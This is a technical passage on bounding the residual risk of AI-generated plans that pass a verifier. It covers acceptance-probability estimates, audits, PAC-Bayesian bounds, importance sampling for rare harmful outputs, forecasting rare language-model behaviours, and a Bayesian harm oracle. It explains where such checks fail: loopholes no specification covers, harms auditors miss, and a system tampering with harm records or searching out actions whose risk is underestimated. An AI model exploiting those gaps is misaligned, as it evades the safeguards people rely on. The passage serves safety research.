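How strongly a system should select among verified plans depends on κ, the residual risk of a plan drawn at random from those the verifier accepts. Developers can estimate κ by auditing accepted plans. If they know the base distribution's harm rate and have a reliable figure for the acceptance probability a, they can instead divide the harm rate by a.

### Measuring the acceptance probability

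If the verifier accepts 100 of 10,000 draws from μ, the natural estimate of a is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. Because a is in the denominator, overestimating it understates the risk. If developers believe that a is 1% when it is really 0.5%, the risk could be twice their limit. They should therefore use a lower confidence bound for a instead of the estimate.

| Draws | Accepted plans | Estimate of a | 95% lower limit | Inflation factor at that limit |
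|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.39% | about 250 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.84% | 119 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.98% | 102 |

The precision depends mainly on the number of accepted plans. When a is one in a million, it takes about 100 million draws to collect 100 accepted plans.

Pooling different requests can also hide a low acceptance probability. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of plans for half of the requests and 0.01% for the other half. The average acceptance probability is about 5%, which suggests an inflation factor of 20. But the inflation factors for the two halves are 10 and 10,000, which average 5,005. Developers can avoid this mistake by averaging the number of draws each request takes to get an accepted plan. A cap on retries would cut off the longest runs and make this average too low.

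### Auditing accepted plans

An audit of accepted plans measures κ directly, without an estimate of a. If the true risk is κ, the chance that n independently drawn plans are all harmless is (1 − κ)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when κ is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If auditors find no harm in n plans, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is therefore about 3/n.

To show that the risk is below 0.01%, auditors have to examine about 30,000 accepted plans and find none harmful. At a = 1%, the system needs about 3 million draws to produce that many. If the auditors find one harmful plan, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

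A system that meets the standard can still fail this test. If its true risk is 0.005%, half the permitted level, auditors would find at least one harmful plan among 30,000 about 78% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the system needs a true risk no higher than about one in 585,000.

The limit of 3/n assumes that auditors recognize every harm. If they recognize only a fraction s, the limit becomes 3/(sn). Developers can estimate s by hiding plans they know to be harmful among the others and counting how many the auditors catch. But developers can only plant the kinds of harm they already know about. If the auditors work from the same list of hazards as the people who wrote the specification, and the list omits blocked ambulance bays, they may approve every plan that blocks one even if they catch every planted collision. For harms missing from the list, s is zero, so 30,000 audits that find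 no harm provide no information about how often those harms occur.

Delayed harm also lowers s. If auditors check for harm a month after each delivery, but the noise from night deliveries damages residents' health over five years, they will record nearly all of those deliveries as harmless. Reading the plan instead of waiting for its results helps only if the auditor can foresee the damage.

The audited plans also have to be generated under the conditions in which the system will be used. Audits in July, for example, can't measure the risk from icy roads. If the system will choose the top-ranked plan in use, auditors should examine plans chosen by the same ranking, because an audit of randomly chosen plans gives no useful limit on the risk from top-ranked ones.

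When developers add a stricter check, they can divide the old limit on the residual risk by the fraction of previously accepted plans that pass the new check, without starting the estimate again.

### Using the base distribution's record

The other method uses the bound μ(U)/a, where U contains every plan that does unmodelled harm. If a record shows that at most one plan in ten million from the base distribution does such harm, and a is 1%, the residual risk is at most one in 100,000. If we instead use 0.84%, the lower limit on a from 10,000 draws, the risk is at most one in 84,000. The upper limit on μ(U) and the lower limit on a can each be wrong, so developers who want 95% confidence in the result should set both at 97.5%.

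By the same rule of 3/n, showing that the harm rate is below one in ten million would take a record of about 30 million harmless plans. Showing that the residual risk is below 0.01% at a = 1% would take 3 million, the same as the number of draws in the audit. The audit takes less work because the verifier discards 99% of the draws and auditors examine only the rest.

However, a record has its own advantages, because people have already carried out the plans in all kinds of weather and slow harms from the older plans have had time to appear. But the record includes only the harms that people noticed and reported. If a patient died because a van blocked an ambulance, the hospital may have recorded the death without connecting it to the delivery. If the record contains only a tenth of the actual harms, the bound has to be ten times higher.

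The record must also describe the distribution the system draws from. A record of human dispatchers doesn't directly cover a model that imitates them. As in the earlier example, even a close imitator could give 1% of its probability to plans no person would produce. That 1% is 100,000 times the harm rate here.

Rare kinds of requests cause a similar problem. Suppose all the recorded harm comes from the 1% of deliveries that go to hospitals. The harm rate for those deliveries is then one in 100,000, compared with one in ten million overall. If the verifier accepts only 0.1% of hospital plans, the bound for hospital deliveries is 1%, a thousand times the bound for deliveries overall.

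The bound assumes that every harmful plan passes. The acceptance ratio could tighten the bound, but developers can measure this ratio only for harms they know how to find.

### When the verifier is a set of random tests

If the verifier consists of random tests, the bound can depend on the logarithm of 1/a rather than on 1/a. Suppose μ produces computer programs, and the verifier accepts a program if it answers correctly on m inputs drawn independently from those that users will supply. A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes all m tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).

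The expected base probability of programs that are wrong at least this often and still pass is therefore at most e^(−εm) too. By Markov's inequality, the actual base probability exceeds this by a factor of more than 1/δ with probability at most δ. Dividing by a gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of accepted programs with an error rate of at least ε ≤ e^(−εm)/(δa).

The inflation factor remains, but each extra test shrinks the loophole mass by a constant factor, so a modest number of extra tests offsets it. Suppose developers want at most 0.1% of accepted programs to be wrong on 1% or more of inputs, and set δ at 5%. They need about 1,450 tests if a = 1% and about 2,370 if a is one in a million.

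McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved a bound on the average error of the accepted programs. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayesian" refers to the base distribution, which plays the part of a prior. Valle Pérez, Louis and Camargo (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, state the theorem in a form that becomes, in the notation used here,

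average error ≤ [ln(1/a) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1] / m.

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of tests, for any base distribution that developers fix before they see the tests. With 10,000 tests, δ = 5% and a = 1%, the four terms are 4.6, 3.0, 18.4 and 1. Their sum is 27, so the average error is at most 0.27%.

| Acceptance probability | Inflation factor | Bound on average error with 10,000 tests |
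|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.36% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 0.50% |

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, generalized the theorem by replacing ln(1/a) with the KL divergence from the base distribution, which equals ln(1/a) for the restricted distribution. The general theorem applies to any way of choosing among programs, including programs that fail some tests. But its bound is weaker when every test passes, because it involves a square root. In the example with a = 1%, the bound is 3.1% instead of 0.27%.

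A low average could include a few very bad programs. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) therefore proves a version of the bound for a single draw. It adds a term ln(1/γ), where γ is the chance that the drawn program's error rate exceeds the bound. With the same figures and γ at one in a million, the program's error rate is at most 0.31%. Making γ smaller raises the bound only slightly because γ, like a, enters through its logarithm.

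Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, study the same procedure with neural networks, under the name "Guess and Check". It draws random networks until one classifies every training example correctly. Their bound uses p, the probability that a random network is right on practically every input, so it doesn't require an estimate of a. To have a 1 − δ chance of an error rate below ε, it is enough to have more than

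[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

training examples. For p of one in a million, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, this is about 2,490 examples. They prove that p can be fairly large even for a very wide network if a much narrower one could do the task, because many settings of the wide network's weights produce the same simple function.

The logarithm doesn't make the bound small for every base distribution. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared a trained network with a learner that picks uniformly from all the yes-or-no functions that fit the training data. For that learner, each newly tested input halves the acceptance probability, so a is 2⁻ᵐ, ln(1/a)/m stays at 0.69, and the bound never falls below 69% however many inputs developers test. This is unsurprising, since a function picked this way is right only half the time on inputs outside the tests. The trained network did much better when the function it had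 to learn was simple.

A formal specification doesn't meet the theorem's premise, because its clauses are requirements that people thought of, not random draws from the conditions of use. For a harm that people thought of, a proof is much stronger than random tests, because it covers every situation in the world model. But a plan that blocks the ambulance bay will always pass a specification that has no clause about blocking it, even if developers add a thousand more clauses about collisions. The loophole mass doesn't shrink as the specification gets longer, so developers have to divide it by *a*, not by a logarithm.

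Using the theorem for unmodelled harm would require trying each candidate plan under thousands of randomly chosen real conditions and recording any harm that followed. At a = 1%, showing an average harm rate of one in a million would take about 44 million trials per candidate. The theorem also doesn't apply if a model revises its plans after seeing which tests they failed.

### Searching for rare harmful outputs

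Plain sampling is inefficient for measuring rare harm. If the loophole mass is one in a million, it takes a million draws on average to see one loophole. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws from a second distribution ν, called the proposal, that makes loopholes common. Each loophole plan y in the sample counts as μ(y)/ν(y), and every other plan counts as zero. The average is an unbiased estimate of μ(L).

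For example, suppose the proposal makes every loophole 500,000 times as likely as μ does, and about half of 1,000 draws are loopholes. Each loophole counts as 1/500,000, so the average over all the draws is about one in a million. However, if the proposal never produces some of the loopholes, the estimate will be too low, and the sample will contain no sign of the error.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a language model as such a proposal, so that it produces outputs that have low reward but are still fairly likely under the main model. Their method, RePULSe, uses these outputs to train the main model rather than to estimate the total probability of bad outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it,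 which happens less often as training succeeds. RePULSe uses the proposal to keep finding bad outputs and lowers their probability.

In one small experiment, a language model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The outputs were so short that Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of producing a word from a list consisting mostly of swear words. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. Training with RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

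The search still needs a reward that is low for harmful outputs. If the reward for a delivery plan does not depend on ambulance access, it will not steer the proposal toward plans that block ambulance bays. Training on the outputs the search finds also changes the base distribution, so the old record no longer applies.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

Some requests are much more likely than others to produce harm, and a small test may not include the worst ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce harm. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model's output shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They do this by sampling many outputs or by calculating the probability of one particular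 harmful output.

They found that −ln p for the worst requests roughly follows a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has −ln p = 16 and the worst of 1,000 has −ln p = 12. If each further tenfold increase in requests also multiplies −ln p by 0.75, the forecast is 9 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 6.75 for the worst of 100,000.

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
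|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

They fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

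A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten either way is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee. The forecasts are sensitive to which requests are in the test set. Jones and colleagues tested them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale and assumed that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Users who adapt their requests to the model would break this assumption.

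In verified sampling, developers could apply the method to the accepted plans for each request. It would suit a harm that they can recognize but can't yet express in a specification. They would still have to name the harm before measuring its probability. Jones and colleagues also compare forecasting with optimizing for bad behaviour. An optimizer can find behaviour too rare to matter in use and miss behaviour that does matter.

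### Bounding harm when the right world model is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses errors in the world model. Its system uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the harm from each action and rejects any action whose estimate is above a threshold.

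To find the cautious estimate, the system ranks the theories by their updated probabilities. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. The table applies this to a van's plan.

| Theory | Updated probability | Share of running total | Chance of harm |
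|---|---|---|---|
| the road is dry | 70% | 100% | 0.01% |
| the road is icy on some mornings | 25% | 26% | 2% |
| the brakes are faulty | 5% | 5% | 40% |

With α = 10%, the system drops the theory about faulty brakes and estimates a 2% probability of harm. With α = 4%, it keeps all three theories and estimates 40%. The weighted average over the theories is 2.5%, so using a large α can be less cautious than averaging.

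Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. If the true theory's prior probability is 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.5%. They also prove that after enough independent observations from a fixed distribution, the theory with the highest product of updated probability and predicted harm will predict a probability of harm no lower than the true one. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

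Unlike a limit from an audit of randomly chosen plans, the first guarantee covers every action at once, so it holds even if a maximizer chooses among the actions that pass. But the total risk includes the chance that the guarantee fails, so for a single plan it can be as high as the threshold plus δ. If people will accept a total of 0.01% and split it equally between the threshold and δ, then δ is 0.005%, and α must be below one in 200,000 if the true theory has a prior of 10%. Such a small α brings in many improbable theories, any of which can lead the system to reject a harmless plan.

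They tested this trade-off in a simple game with ten possible actions. The agent sought high rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to averaging over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

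Even a system that knew the true theory often exploded when the threshold was 10%. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%. Developers therefore have to set the threshold according to how many actions they expect the system to take.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the system considers. If none of the theories has a variable for the ambulance, the van's plan may look safe under all of them. Bengio and colleagues don't require people to write a formal definition of harm, but they require data with information about harm, and they leave the design of such data to future work.

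The paper also discusses harm that goes unrecorded. One theory might predict harm itself, while another predicts only what the records will show. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. With a small enough α, the system is likely to keep both, so it can avoid a first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful. But if the records have always missed delayed harm, the data will favour the theory about records, and the system may eventually drop the true one.

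Calculating the updated probabilities exactly is impractical for any realistic set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks. The approximations will contain errors, and an agent that searches for high-scoring actions may find ones whose risk is underestimated. They list this as an open problem, along with finding the cautious theories quickly and limiting how many harmless actions the system rejects.
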